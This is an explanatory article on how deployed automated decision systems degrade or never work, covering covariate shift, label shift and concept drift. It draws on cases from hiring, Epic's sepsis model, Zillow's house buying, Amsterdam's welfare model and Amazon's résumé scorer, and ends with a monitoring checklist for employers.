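# When deployed AI stops working: withdrawn hiring systems and how to monitor and retire automated decisions

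## What can change after a model goes into use

An automated decision system is software whose score or recommendation decides, or helps to decide, what happens to a person. Employers use such systems to sort job applicants, hospitals to identify high-risk patients, and welfare agencies to choose which claims to investigate. Most of these systems use a statistical model built from past records. Deployment means using that model on real cases rather than in tests. The records end when the model is built, but applicants, jobs and often the software itself keep changing. Some deployed models get worse as a result, while others never worked well and were deployed without anyone checking.

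Hiring shows both problems clearly because there are many applicants and an employer seldom learns what happened to the people it turned away.

### How a hiring model works

*Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) divides hiring into four rough stages: sourcing, screening, interviewing and selection. Employers use scoring models mostly at the screening stage, where they have to cut the applications down to a number that people can read.

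To build such a model, a vendor needs examples of people and an outcome to predict. The examples may be past applications, as with the résumé scorer that Amazon built and abandoned, or the employer's current staff. The employer usually picks the outcome, such as performance reviews, sales figures or how long people stay. A "suitable" applicant is then one who is likely to do well on that measure. The vendor fits the model to predict the outcome from the information about each person. The model then scores each new applicant, and a cut-off turns the score into a recommendation, which the employer acts on.

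The vendor pymetrics used online games to assess job applicants. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained its records for about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. For each client, the vendor built a model using the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role as positive examples and random profiles from its own database as negative ones. The model scored applicants from 0 to 1, and about 42% of applications scored below 0.5, which meant "do not recommend". The average position drew 2,404 applications, so a recruiter was unlikely to look at those below the cutoff. A model built this way predicts whether a person plays the games like current staff, which is not the same as predicting whether they would do the job well.

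One model can also serve several employers. Bommasani and colleagues counted 42 pymetrics models that screened applicants for more than one company. Other vendors sell ready-made tests, which appeal to employers with too few staff to base a model on. These tests fit the job less closely.

The main kinds of hiring tool differ in their inputs. Résumé scorers extract skills and experience and match them to a job description. Video-interview tools score recorded answers based on the candidate's words, voice and, in some products, face. Game-based tests measure things like reaction time and appetite for risk. In language-model screening, the newest kind, the employer gives a general-purpose language model the résumé, the job requirements and instructions, and asks for a score or a shortlist. Employers often combine tools from several vendors, which makes it hard to trace where a bias came from,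 according to *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026).

### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

Distribution shift is any difference between the data behind a model and the data it meets in use. Write x for the information about an applicant and y for the outcome, here "suitable" or "unsuitable". P(x) describes how common each kind of application is. P(y) is the share of applicants who are suitable. P(y|x) is the chance that an applicant with a given x is suitable, and this is the quantity a hiring model tries to estimate. They fit together in one identity:

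P(x, y) = P(y|x) P(x) = P(x|y) P(y)

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on software that tracks what students know, classifies shifts by which part of this identity changes.

Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays the same. Suppose an employer that used to recruit at local colleges starts advertising nationally, and half the applicants are now mid-career. A person with a given background is as likely as ever to do the job well, but the model may still do badly on the mid-career applicants because it was trained on few people like them.

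Label shift is a change in P(y) while P(x|y) stays the same. For example, a rival firm closes and many of its experienced staff apply, raising the share of suitable applicants from 30% to 50%. Suitable applicants look the same as before, and so do unsuitable ones. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) uses the name prior probability shift for this and describes its difference from covariate shift as subtle. The difference is that label shift also changes P(y|x), since Bayes' rule gives P(y|x) = P(x|y) P(y) / P(x). An applicant with the same résumé now has a different probability of being suitable because the mix of applicants has changed.

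Concept drift is a change in P(y|x) with no change in P(x). Suppose a call centre moves from telephone to written chat. The same sort of people apply, but a confident speaking voice no longer goes with good performance. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* describes concept drift as perhaps the hardest of the three to adapt to, because P(y|x) is what the model estimates. To correct for it, an employer needs new outcome data from people who have done the changed job, which takes months to collect.

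The definitions treat each shift separately, but Holzinger and Colletti (2026) point out in *Drift Happens* that the shifts rarely come one at a time.

### The same model with three times the applications

Label shift alone can make a screener much less useful. Suppose a screener passes 80% of suitable applicants and 20% of unsuitable ones, and 300 of 1,000 applicants are suitable. It passes 380 people, of whom 63% are suitable. If applications triple while the number of suitable people stays at 300, it passes 780 people, of whom 31% are suitable.

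| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Suitable applicants | 300 | 300 |
| Suitable applicants who pass | 240 | 240 |
| Unsuitable applicants who pass | 140 | 540 |
| All who pass | 380 | 780 |
| Share of those passing who are suitable | 63% | 31% |
| Share of all applicants sorted correctly | 80% | 80% |

The model has not changed. It still passes 80% of suitable applicants and 20% of unsuitable ones, and its overall accuracy is the same. But the recruiter now has twice as many files to read, and two out of three come from unsuitable applicants, up from about one in three. To bring the share of suitable applicants in those files back to 63%, the employer would need a much better screener, one that passes only about 5% of unsuitable applicants while still passing 80% of suitable ones.

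A suitable applicant is four times as likely to pass as an unsuitable one (80% against 20%), so the odds of being suitable are four times as high among those who pass as among all applicants. If 300 applicants are suitable and 700 are not, 240 suitable and 140 unsuitable applicants pass. With 2,700 unsuitable applicants instead of 700, the same 240 suitable applicants pass, along with 540 unsuitable ones.

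A tripling is plausible. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) puts applications for entry-level jobs at nearly three times their 2022 level, partly because AI tools have made applying so easy. The fixed 300 and the 20% are both assumptions. If the extra applicants resemble suitable ones more closely than the earlier unsuitable applicants did, more of them will pass and the result will be worse.

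A medical model changed in a very similar way. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) recalculated five years of scores from a US Veterans Health Administration model that estimates a patient's risk of hospital admission or death within 90 days. They treated the top tenth of scores as high risk and found no significant drift in the model's performance through the 2019 outcomes. By 2021, the share of high-risk patients who were admitted or died had fallen from 18.3% to 14.3%, though the model still flagged roughly the same share of all the patients who were admitted or died. Over the same period, the outcome became rarer, falling from 3.8% of patients to 3.0%, mostly between the March 2019 and March 2020 measurements. Reducing 18.3% in the same proportion gives 14.4%, so the rarer outcome is enough to account for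 nearly the whole decline. Unlike the hiring system's cut-off, a percentile cut-off always flags about a tenth of patients, so the list staff received became less accurate but did not double in length.

### Applicants who adapt and vendors who update

In those examples the world moved and the model stood still. Two other changes come from the system's own use and upkeep.

People change their behavior in response to a screener. Once applicants learn that a phrase gets résumés through, they include it, and it no longer distinguishes suitable candidates from the rest. This is concept drift caused by the screener itself. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) warns that both candidates and hiring staff could exploit language-model screeners to get the decisions they want unless the surrounding system enforces the rules.

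The vendor may also replace the model underneath the product, while the employer sees the same screen and the same scale from 0 to 100. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) put 14 language models through the same test with paired résumés, using 24,024 paired job postings per model, and found that the direction of racial bias reversed across model generations. An employer therefore cannot assume that an audit of one version applies to the next.

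Smaller changes also matter. *Can AI Judge You?* treats a language-model screener as the whole configuration of screening rules, prompts, interface and permissions, so rewording a prompt creates a new system even if the model is unchanged. Systems that keep a memory between sessions can degrade without any update. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) attributes this to drift in the stored memory while the model's weights stay fixed. Infrastructure changes can also affect systems that don't use language models. When Bommasani and colleagues asked pymetrics to re-score 1,000 past applicants, only 939 had usable results because the vendor's infrastructure had changed. If an employer has to explain an old rejection, it may find that nobody can reproduce the score.

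### How models age

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt to measure how often models in general get worse with time. They tested four standard types of model on 32 datasets covering weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices. For each simulated deployment, they trained a model on one year of data ending on a random date, tested it on data from some time later, and divided the later error by the error at the start. Quality degraded in 91% of the 128 pairings of model and dataset.

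That widely quoted figure needs careful interpretation because it covers everything from gradual decline to sudden collapse. On one dataset, a neural network performed well for about a year before breaking down, while a simple linear model trained on the same data stayed accurate throughout. Vela and colleagues conclude that ageing is separate from drift in the data, but their study design doesn't support so strong a conclusion. They excluded datasets with abrupt jumps in the outcome, but slow changes in P(y|x) could still have contributed to the decline.

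Results from later studies are more varied. In *TabReD* (2024), a collection of industrial datasets in table form, error rose over time on some datasets, followed the seasons on others, and seemed to fall on a loan-default dataset. Even on the loan-default dataset, a model trained on more recent data would have done better, so a flat or falling error rate can hide accuracy lost by not retraining.

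Holzinger and Colletti tested whether the type of model affects how much accuracy it loses over time, using a century of American school portraits, a decade of product reviews and 25 years of scientific abstracts. On the portraits, which the models had to classify as male or female, the most accurate networks scored about 93% on the period they were trained on and lost nearly 14 points on later years. The crudest model started at 69% and lost only 7 points. The best models declined fastest, but at 79% they were still well ahead of the crudest one on average, and lost their lead only across the longest gaps between training and test data. On the abstracts, the types of model trained for the task all lost about three points. Holzinger and Colletti ran no formal significance tests and did not match the models for size, so the portrait result justifies only caution about relying on accuracy at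 launch.

In *Temporal Generalization*, Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025) tried to prepare models for the future by averaging past versions of a model or projecting their trend forward. On language and image tasks, no method consistently beat using the latest version.

All of these experiments used stored data. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four clinical systems in live use whose models and thresholds nobody changed. All four moved away from their validation performance, and the decline was more closely associated with changes in workflow, such as missing or late inputs, than with changes in the patients. This is one author's study of anonymised systems in a single organisation, so it cannot give a general rate of decline. None of these studies used hiring data, and how fast a hiring model's performance declines remains an open question.

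### Stopped working or never worked

Vela and colleagues studied only models that predicted well at the start. Employers do not screen out the others, so some of the models they use may never have worked. A model has stopped working if its scores once predicted the outcome and no longer do, but it never worked if they did not predict the outcome at launch either. Both cases look the same to a recruiter, who sees a ranked list and disappointing hires.

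A model that has stopped working and one that never worked need different checks. To detect the first, an employer compares current applications, scores and results of the people hired with those at launch. That comparison can't detect a model that never worked. If a screener gives out random scores and passes half of all applicants, its scores and pass rate will look much the same every year. Only a test of validity, the degree to which a score predicts what its seller claims, will expose the fault, and the employer should run that test before launch. A model that passes can still stop working if the job or the applicants later change.

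It can be hard to tell whether a model has stopped working or never worked. Raghavan and colleagues warn that correlations no expert can explain, such as one between the cadence of a voice and job performance, may not last or hold elsewhere. A model built on such a correlation can pass its first test by luck and then, a year later, seem to have got worse.

Evidence that deployed models are valid is limited. Raghavan and colleagues reviewed the websites of 18 vendors in April 2019, and most did not make clear whether the vendor validated its models. Bommasani and colleagues had millions of scores but could not measure validity because they had no independent record of how good the applicants were. For language-model screening, *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) notes that earlier work on accuracy relied on agreement with human raters or overlap with past hires. Such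 agreement shows that a model copies recruiters, who may have been wrong. In medicine, Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 56 models that had reached clinical use in *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* and found external validation, a test on data from elsewhere, for only 27% of them.

Hiring presents a further obstacle, known as selective labels. The employer learns outcomes only for the people the system let through. In the worked example, the screener rejects 60 of the 300 suitable applicants, and nobody ever finds out that they were suitable. If there are fewer good hires the next year, the employer cannot tell from the records of the people hired whether fewer suitable people applied or the screener rejected more of them.

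## Foreseeing the changes that break a model: cases from hospitals, house buying and welfare

An employer that learns outcomes late, and only for the people it hired, can't count on those outcomes to warn it that a screener is failing. Before launch, though, it can write down which changes would break the model, what the first sign of each would be and who would act. Operators often learn which changes break a model only after launch. In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Moharana and colleagues (2024) studied 40 systems that critics wanted stopped. Operators had abandoned 24 of them, mostly after deployment. These were well-documented disputes, so they don't show how often deployed systems in general are abandoned.

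Medicine already has a starting list of changes that can break a model. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to a medical journal, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) sort the causes into changes in technology, in population and setting, and in behavior. For each cause, they give an example, say who should notice it and suggest a remedy. One co-author chaired the hospital committee that switched off the sepsis model described next.

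### Epic's sepsis model

In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, whose records software many US hospitals use, released a model in 2018 to detect sepsis early. Version 1 was a logistic regression that added up inputs such as vital signs, laboratory results and medication orders, each multiplied by a fixed weight. The model rescored each patient every 15 minutes, and a score at or above a set threshold triggered an alert.

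The model performed badly even before anything changed. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan, covering 38,455 hospitalizations between December 2018 and October 2019. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports an AUC of 0.63, substantially worse than Epic's own figure. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. At an alert threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). It still raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalizations (18%), and only about one in eight of those involved sepsis. In most of the cases it caught, the patient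 got antibiotics in time anyway. The 183 exceptions amount to one for every 38 hospitalizations with an alert.

The two AUC figures differ partly because they use different definitions of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but objected that Epic defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which he considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning.

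When COVID-19 arrived, hospitals cancelled routine operations, and the remaining patients were sicker. At Michigan, nurses reported too many sepsis alerts within about a month of the first COVID-19 admission. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts in the three weeks before and after the first case. The number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

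The known cost was staff attention. Neither study measured whether the extra or missing alerts harmed patients.

Michigan's committee switched the alerts off in April 2020. In practice this was a suspension, although Finlayson and colleagues write that the committee decommissioned the model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that Michigan was using version 1 for live alerts again before it moved to version 2 in late 2024. A suspension can make sense because some shifts are temporary. *Deployment of a Robust and Explainable Mortality Prediction Model* (2023) reports that two laboratory inputs to another hospital model differed significantly from the training data in 2021 but not in 2023.

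Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that it began work on a new version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan validation appeared. It released version 2 in 2022, with a different definition of sepsis and the option to train the model on each hospital's own records. In 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems, Wong and colleagues found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 for version 2, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged encounters involved sepsis, so most alerts were still false. By August 2025, 95 organizations used version 2 and more than 100 still used version 1.

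Sources classify the shift differently. Finlayson and colleagues describe concept drift, in which the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis changed during the pandemic. *Algorithm Fairness in AI for Medicine and Healthcare* (2021) gives the same episode as an example of label shift, though it uses "label shift" and "concept shift" interchangeably.

The rise in alerts shows that P(x) changed, because version 1's weights were fixed and only different inputs could produce more alerts. Losing healthier patients would raise the share of patients with alerts but not the number of alerts, so the extra 410 a day must have come from patients who were sicker than before or had COVID-19. Pure label shift is unlikely, since it requires patients without sepsis to look the same as before, and many now had a fever from a virus. Showing that P(y|x) changed too would require comparing the alerts with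 sepsis diagnoses, but the 24-hospital study did not measure accuracy. The result would also depend on how sepsis was defined, since a hospital that counted severe COVID-19 as sepsis would judge many of the extra alerts correct.

Whichever shift it was, version 1 had not worked well at Michigan even in its first two years. *Beyond One-Time Validation* (2024) accepts that developers might not have foreseen a pandemic, but argues that local validation could have exposed poor performance at new hospitals. In the 2026 study, the score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases than it expected, even if nothing changed over time.

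### A change that hospitals could see coming

A hospital can foresee a new coding system more easily than a pandemic, because it knows the date of the change. In October 2015, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston replaced the ICD-9 diagnosis codes in its records with ICD-10. In *AI Gone Astray*, Yang, Karstens and colleagues (2022) used the hospital's intensive-care records to study how such changes affect a sepsis model. Epic's model was not public, so they built their own using the types of input Epic's was known to use. They trained it on patients from 2008 to 2010 and tested it on later ones.

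| Model | AUC, 2008–2010 | AUC, 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, Epic's types of input | 0.729 | 0.525 |
| Same network without diagnosis codes | 0.716 | 0.671 |
| Logistic regression, Epic's types of input | 0.706 | 0.626 |
| Same regression without diagnosis codes | 0.715 | 0.633 |
| Neural network, vital signs and age only | 0.723 | 0.707 |

The neural network's predictions ended up close to guessing. Before the switch, an empty diabetes field meant the patient had no recorded diabetes. Afterwards, it could also mean the diagnosis was recorded under a code the model had never seen. Both the inputs and the meaning of an empty field had changed, so this was covariate shift and concept drift together. The codes also added little when Yang and colleagues trained and tested the network on all years mixed together. It scored 0.787 with the codes and 0.783 without them.

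Yang and colleagues call the coding switch a major cause of the decline. Their results support this for the neural network but not for the regression, which lost about 0.08 with or without the codes. Epic's version 1 was also a regression, so the fall to 0.525 is weak evidence of what happened to Epic's product.

They also found that staff were taking fewer microbiology samples early in a patient's stay, and that the average recorded start of sepsis had moved from 9 hours after admission to 12. The study dated sepsis partly by when clinicians ordered tests and antibiotics, so a change in testing can shift the recorded start even if patients fall ill at the same time as before. An employer would have the same problem if it changed its performance reviews and then compared new hires with old ones.

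### Zillow's house-buying programme

Zillow Offers priced houses rather than assessing people, but its losses are unusually well documented. The property-listings company started the programme in 2018 to buy homes directly from their owners, renovate them and resell them, so it had to forecast each home's resale price months ahead. Its public valuation model, the Zestimate, estimates what a home is worth now. Zillow Group's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2021, reports a median error for the Zestimate of 2.65% for homes listed for sale and 7.26% for other homes. Those figures don't measure how well the company could forecast a price six months ahead.

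The US housing market changed in the middle of 2021. Fortune (2021) reported that home prices had risen a record 19.9% in the year to August, but that their growth was starting to slow. It also cited Bank of America data showing that, in the price range where Zillow seemed to buy most, annual growth in the number of homes sold fell from 48% in May to about 3%.

The first public sign of trouble came in October, when Zillow stopped buying homes for the rest of the year. It blamed a backlog of renovations and shortages of workers and supplies, according to Newsday's *Zillow to close its home-flipping division, lay off 25% of staff*. About two weeks later it announced that it would close the programme. The company wrote down its stock of homes by $304 million because it had paid more for homes in the third quarter than it now expected to sell them for (Zillow Group, 2021). It expected to lose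 another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had yet to buy. Purchases continued after the announcement because some homes were already under contract.

Zillow Group later reported a loss of $650 million for the division that year, before interest, depreciation and some other costs. By a different measure, The Real Deal (2022) puts the loss on house-flipping at more than $880 million. About 2,000 people, a quarter of the staff, lost their jobs.

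Zillow's chief executive blamed the difficulty of forecasting prices. The write-down partly supports his explanation, since it accounts for $304 million of the division's $422 million pre-tax loss that quarter. But the loss also depended on how many homes the company chose to buy. Michigan Public (2021) reports that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the quarter and sold 3,032. The write-down averages about $31,000 per home bought. If Zillow had bought a third as many, the same forecasting error would have cost about a third as much. The renovation backlog also made forecasting harder, because the longer a home waits, the further ahead the company has to predict its price.

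The programme was also losing money before the market slowed. Zillow's accounts show a pre-tax loss of $254 million for the division in the first nine months of 2020. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* reports that the company also thought the programme would need too much capital. Forecasting errors explain most of the loss in the third quarter of 2021, but buying homes so quickly made those errors dangerous. The earlier losses suggest that the business was weak even without them.

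The slowdown fits concept drift, because the same house in the same condition no longer resold for the price that recent sales implied. If a company overpays for some houses and underpays for others, much of the error cancels out over thousands of purchases. A change across the whole market pushes all the errors in the same direction, so they add up instead.

The forecasts may never have been good enough, and the public figures don't rule this out. When prices rise 19.9% a year, a house gains about 9.5% in six months, so a company that paid 8% too much could still resell it without a loss on the price. A rising market would therefore have hidden bad forecasts. Telling the two explanations apart would require the forecast behind each offer and the eventual sale price, month by month from 2018.

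### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's model failed before it reached regular use, although the city had tried hard to prevent failure. From 2021 the city worked on Smart Check, which scored applications for social assistance and flagged those that seemed to need further investigation. The Dutch government's register of algorithms, hosted on Overheid.nl, describes a model trained on historical data with 15 data points per application. An employee then checked the applications.

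The first version showed bias in testing. The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a commentary rather than a first-hand account, says it unfairly targeted migrants and men, and that the city reweighted the training data to correct this. Reweighting changes how much each past record counts. Suppose investigators had flagged 300 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women. One common method counts each flagged man as 0.83 of a record and each flagged woman as 1.25, then adjusts the unflagged records so that each group still totals 1,000. Both groups then have a flagged share of 25%, so the model can no longer learn from the totals that men are flagged more often.

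This balances only the old records. The weights come from the past mix of applicants, and the other data points can still stand in for sex or origin. If future applicants differ from past ones, or if past investigators were wrong more often about one group than another, the model can still flag one group more than it should.

The city then piloted the corrected model on live applications. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project in 2025, using several versions of the model and pilot data that the city released. The Pulitzer Center, which published their account, says the city found that the system was still not fair and effective. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, some biases remained in the pilot, including one against women, and led the city to scrap the system. If the early version did target men, as the commentary says,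 the bias had reversed.

The city had spent a lot of time and money, and some real applicants went through a system the city later judged unfair. But it ended the project at the pilot stage, before the model became the normal way to handle applications.

The reversal could have come from covariate shift, if the live applicants differed from those in the old records. It could also have come from an overcorrection, errors in the investigators' past decisions, or chance in a limited number of cases. The published summaries don't show which of these was responsible. They do indicate that Smart Check was not a working model that later failed, because the city never showed that it worked on live applications.

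### What a live pilot can test

Amsterdam's pilot exposed a problem that the corrected test results had not. According to the register entry, the city would decide after the pilot whether the new way of working was better for its citizens. That question is reasonable but sets a loose standard. An operator that sets numerical limits before a pilot, such as the largest acceptable gap between groups, will find it harder to explain away a bad result.

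The pilot also has to be large enough. Suppose a model flags 30% of women and 25% of men. A pilot needs about 1,250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level. A pilot of 200 people could easily miss it, or show a gap that isn't there.

Before going live, an operator can run the model silently, so that it scores real cases but the staff who decide don't see the scores. Finlayson and colleagues recommend this when a hospital takes a model into a new setting. It protects people from a bad model and keeps the scores from influencing the outcomes used to judge it. In the 2026 sepsis study, the alerts were live, and Wong and colleagues warn that they may have led clinicians to order more tests and antibiotics. Since the study defined sepsis partly by those orders, this could have made the model look more accurate than it was.

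A silent run has another advantage in hiring. Recruiters who don't see the scores will hire some people the model would have rejected, so months later the employer can compare how those people did with how the high scorers did. This comparison is impossible when the screener is in normal use. The employer still learns nothing about the applicants recruiters turned away. A silent run also can't show how recruiters will behave once they see the scores, so a live pilot has to follow.

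### A worked list for a hiring system

Suppose an employer plans to use a résumé screener for its call-centre jobs. The list below adapts the medical checklist and the three cases to that system. The employer can see the first sign in each row in days or weeks, without waiting for performance reviews.

| Change expected | First sign | Person responsible | Action agreed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
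| Applications surge | More files pass, but recruiters find fewer suitable people in them | Recruitment manager | Read a random sample of passed and rejected files before moving the cut-off |
| The employer recruits in a new region or from a new source | The mix of past employers, schools or experience changes | Recruitment manager | Score the new group silently and have recruiters decide without the scores |
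| The job changes, for example from telephone to chat | A manager rewrites the duties | Hiring manager | Stop using the score for that job until a new validity test |
| A new application form or set of job codes | More blank or unrecognized fields | HR systems administrator | Test old and new formats side by side before the switch |
| The vendor updates the model or someone edits a prompt | Scores change on a saved set of past applications | Owner of the system in HR | Keep the old version until the new one passes the launch tests |
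| Applicants learn what the screener rewards | The same phrases recur, and scores bunch near the top | Lead recruiter | Add a work sample and stop relying on the affected feature |
| The employer changes its performance reviews | HR announces a new form or scale | HR analyst | Use both scales for one review cycle before comparing hires |
| The vendor corrects the model for bias | Live selection rates differ from the test results, for any group | Compliance officer | Return to silent scoring and check every group, not only the one the correction was for |
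| The employer extends the screener to many more jobs | Openings that use the score outnumber those in the validity test | Head of HR | Cap the number of jobs until results from the first ones arrive |
| Something nobody foresaw | The pass rate jumps, or recruiters report odd shortlists | A named manager who can switch the screener off | Have people review all applications while the manager investigates |

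Each row has one responsible person because several of these signs appear outside the team that runs the model. The HR systems administrator knows when the application form will change, and the hiring manager knows when the role will change, but neither is likely to tell the screener's owner unless that is part of their job.

The last row covers events like the pandemic. Michigan could notice that the share of patients with alerts had doubled without having predicted COVID-19. To respond, it needed nurses who could report the increase and a committee with the power to act.

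The employer should also predict which way each figure would move. In the earlier example, when applications tripled, the number of people who passed the screener rose from 380 to 780, but the pass rate fell from 38% to 26%. A manager who watched only the pass rate would think the screener had become stricter, while one who watched only the count might raise the cut-off and so turn away more of the 300 suitable applicants, whose number had not changed.

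## Checking what a model has learned: Amazon's résumé scorer

A list of expected changes helps only if the model worked to begin with. Between 2014 and early 2017, Amazon built a résumé scorer that became famous for its bias against women. People who knew the project also said its recommendations were close to random, which gets far less attention. An employer can test for both faults before launch, but a test for one can easily miss the other.

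### What Amazon built

Most of what the public knows about the project comes from one Reuters report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), which relied on five anonymous sources familiar with the work. Some details come from only one of them, and the report includes no test results.

According to these sources, Amazon set up a team in Edinburgh that grew to about a dozen people. They wanted software that would score résumés from one to five stars and search the web for people worth recruiting. One source said the company hoped to feed in 100 résumés and hire the top five. The team built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and taught each one to recognize about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés.

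The models learned from ten years of résumés sent to Amazon, most of them from men. By 2015 the company had realized that its scores for software developers and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. One source said they also favored verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the models to treat openly gendered terms neutrally, but sources said this did not guarantee that the models wouldn't discriminate in other ways. Executives eventually lost hope in the project, and the company had disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

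The usual explanation is that the models copied a mostly male workforce. Goodman, in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, a commentary for the American Civil Liberties Union, calls this "virtually guaranteed" when software looks for résumés like those in its training data. Without that condition, a shortage of women's résumés is not enough to produce the penalty. Suppose 800 men and 200 women apply and the company hires 10% of each. A model that predicts hiring would then mark down "women's" only by chance. The penalty appears if the company hired a smaller share of the women, or if the model scored résumés by their resemblance to a mostly male set. Dastin doesn't say what outcome Amazon's models predicted, so either explanation is possible.

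### Recommendations close to random

Dastin's sources said that problems with the data led the models to recommend unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and that Amazon shut the project down when the technology was returning almost random results. Retellings tend to emphasize the bias. Meyer (2018), in *Amazon Reportedly Killed an AI Recruitment System*, writes that the team decided it could not stop the discrimination, which goes further than Dastin's sources did. Amazon knew about the bias in 2015 and kept the team going for at least another year or so, which suggests that discovering the bias did not by itself end the project.

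The sources didn't specify what was wrong with the data, but the design suggests two possible causes. First, about 2,500 of the 50,000 terms would appear connected with success at the usual 5% significance level even if none really were. Second, dividing the résumés among 500 jobs and places would have left each model with fewer examples for telling real connections from chance ones.

The other is that the models learned to give little weight to skills that most IT applicants shared, such as writing particular kinds of code. This made sense among those applicants, since a skill that everyone has can't separate the strong from the weak. But most people on the open web can't program, so the same model could easily recommend someone there without the basic skill. This would be covariate shift, which the team could have introduced simply by moving the model from applicants to web profiles.

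### Whether recruiters used it

Accounts differ on whether the scorer affected anyone. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations when searching for new hires but never relied solely on them. In an early version of the story, Arab News' *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), Amazon declined to comment on the tool. In the later Reuters version, Amazon said the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates" but did not dispute that recruiters had looked at the recommendations.

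Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* says, without naming a source, that the project never got beyond a trial or development phase and never returned strong candidates. AlphaStreet's *All those instances when A.I. tools created a mess for Amazon* (2018) gives almost the same account. Both articles may well be based on the same briefing, so neither independently confirms the other.

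Amazon and the sources could both be right, since recruiters in a trial can look at a list of suggestions without formally using it to evaluate anyone. If recruiters consulted the list while filling real jobs, Amazon deployed the scorer on a small scale; otherwise, it failed in development. Either way, this was not a production failure, which would be the breakdown of a system that routinely decided who got an interview. None of these accounts identifies anyone who missed out on a job because of the scorer, though people the web search passed over would never have known that Amazon had considered them.

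There is also no sign that the scorer ever predicted well, so it belongs with the models that never worked. The anonymous accounts are better evidence of how a résumé model can go wrong than of how much harm this one did.

### Why deleting words does not delete the signal

When Amazon neutralized "women's", it removed one clue to an applicant's sex and left many others. A feature that stands in for another is called a proxy.

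Suppose an employer trains a model on 1,000 past applications, 800 from men and 200 from women. The employer hired 20% of the men and 5% of the women. It deletes every openly gendered word but leaves the verb "executed", which appears on half of the men's résumés and a tenth of the women's. The verb had no effect on hiring, so within each sex, applicants who used it were hired at the same rate as those who didn't.

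| | With "executed" | Without "executed" |
|---|---|---|
| Men who applied | 400 | 400 |
| Women who applied | 20 | 180 |
| Men hired | 80 | 80 |
| Women hired | 1 | 9 |
| Share of applicants hired | 19.3% | 15.3% |

The model has no information about anyone's sex. It still gives a higher score to people who wrote "executed", because a larger share of them got jobs, only because more of them are men. A cut-off can turn a difference of only four percentage points into a much larger one. If the employer advances only the higher-scoring group, it advances 50% of the men and 10% of the women. A woman's chance of advancing is then a fifth of a man's, whereas under the old recruiters her chance of being hired was a quarter of his.

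The employer could delete "executed" as well, but "captured" would remain. If each word is five times as common on men's résumés and the two occur independently, a résumé with both is 25 times as common among men. Nobody can check whether each of 50,000 terms, alone or in combination, indicates an applicant's sex. Deleting every term that does would also remove real qualifications, such as a programming language that more men than women list.

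Reweighting the records, as Amsterdam did with its welfare model, would work better in this example. If the weights give men and women the same hired share, the advantage of "executed" disappears, but only because the verb carries no information except sex. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025), an audit of AI tools that score résumés, cites a study of age discrimination that shows how such corrections can mislead. After the researchers equalized the groups' outcomes in this way, their models looked unbiased by conventional measures, but a gap of 10 percentage points remained once they corrected the biased outcomes in the test data.

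### Past hiring and job performance

A hiring record shows whom recruiters chose, which is only loosely related to who would have done the job well. A strong applicant who applied after the company had filled the post is recorded as a rejection, and a hire who performed badly is recorded as a success.

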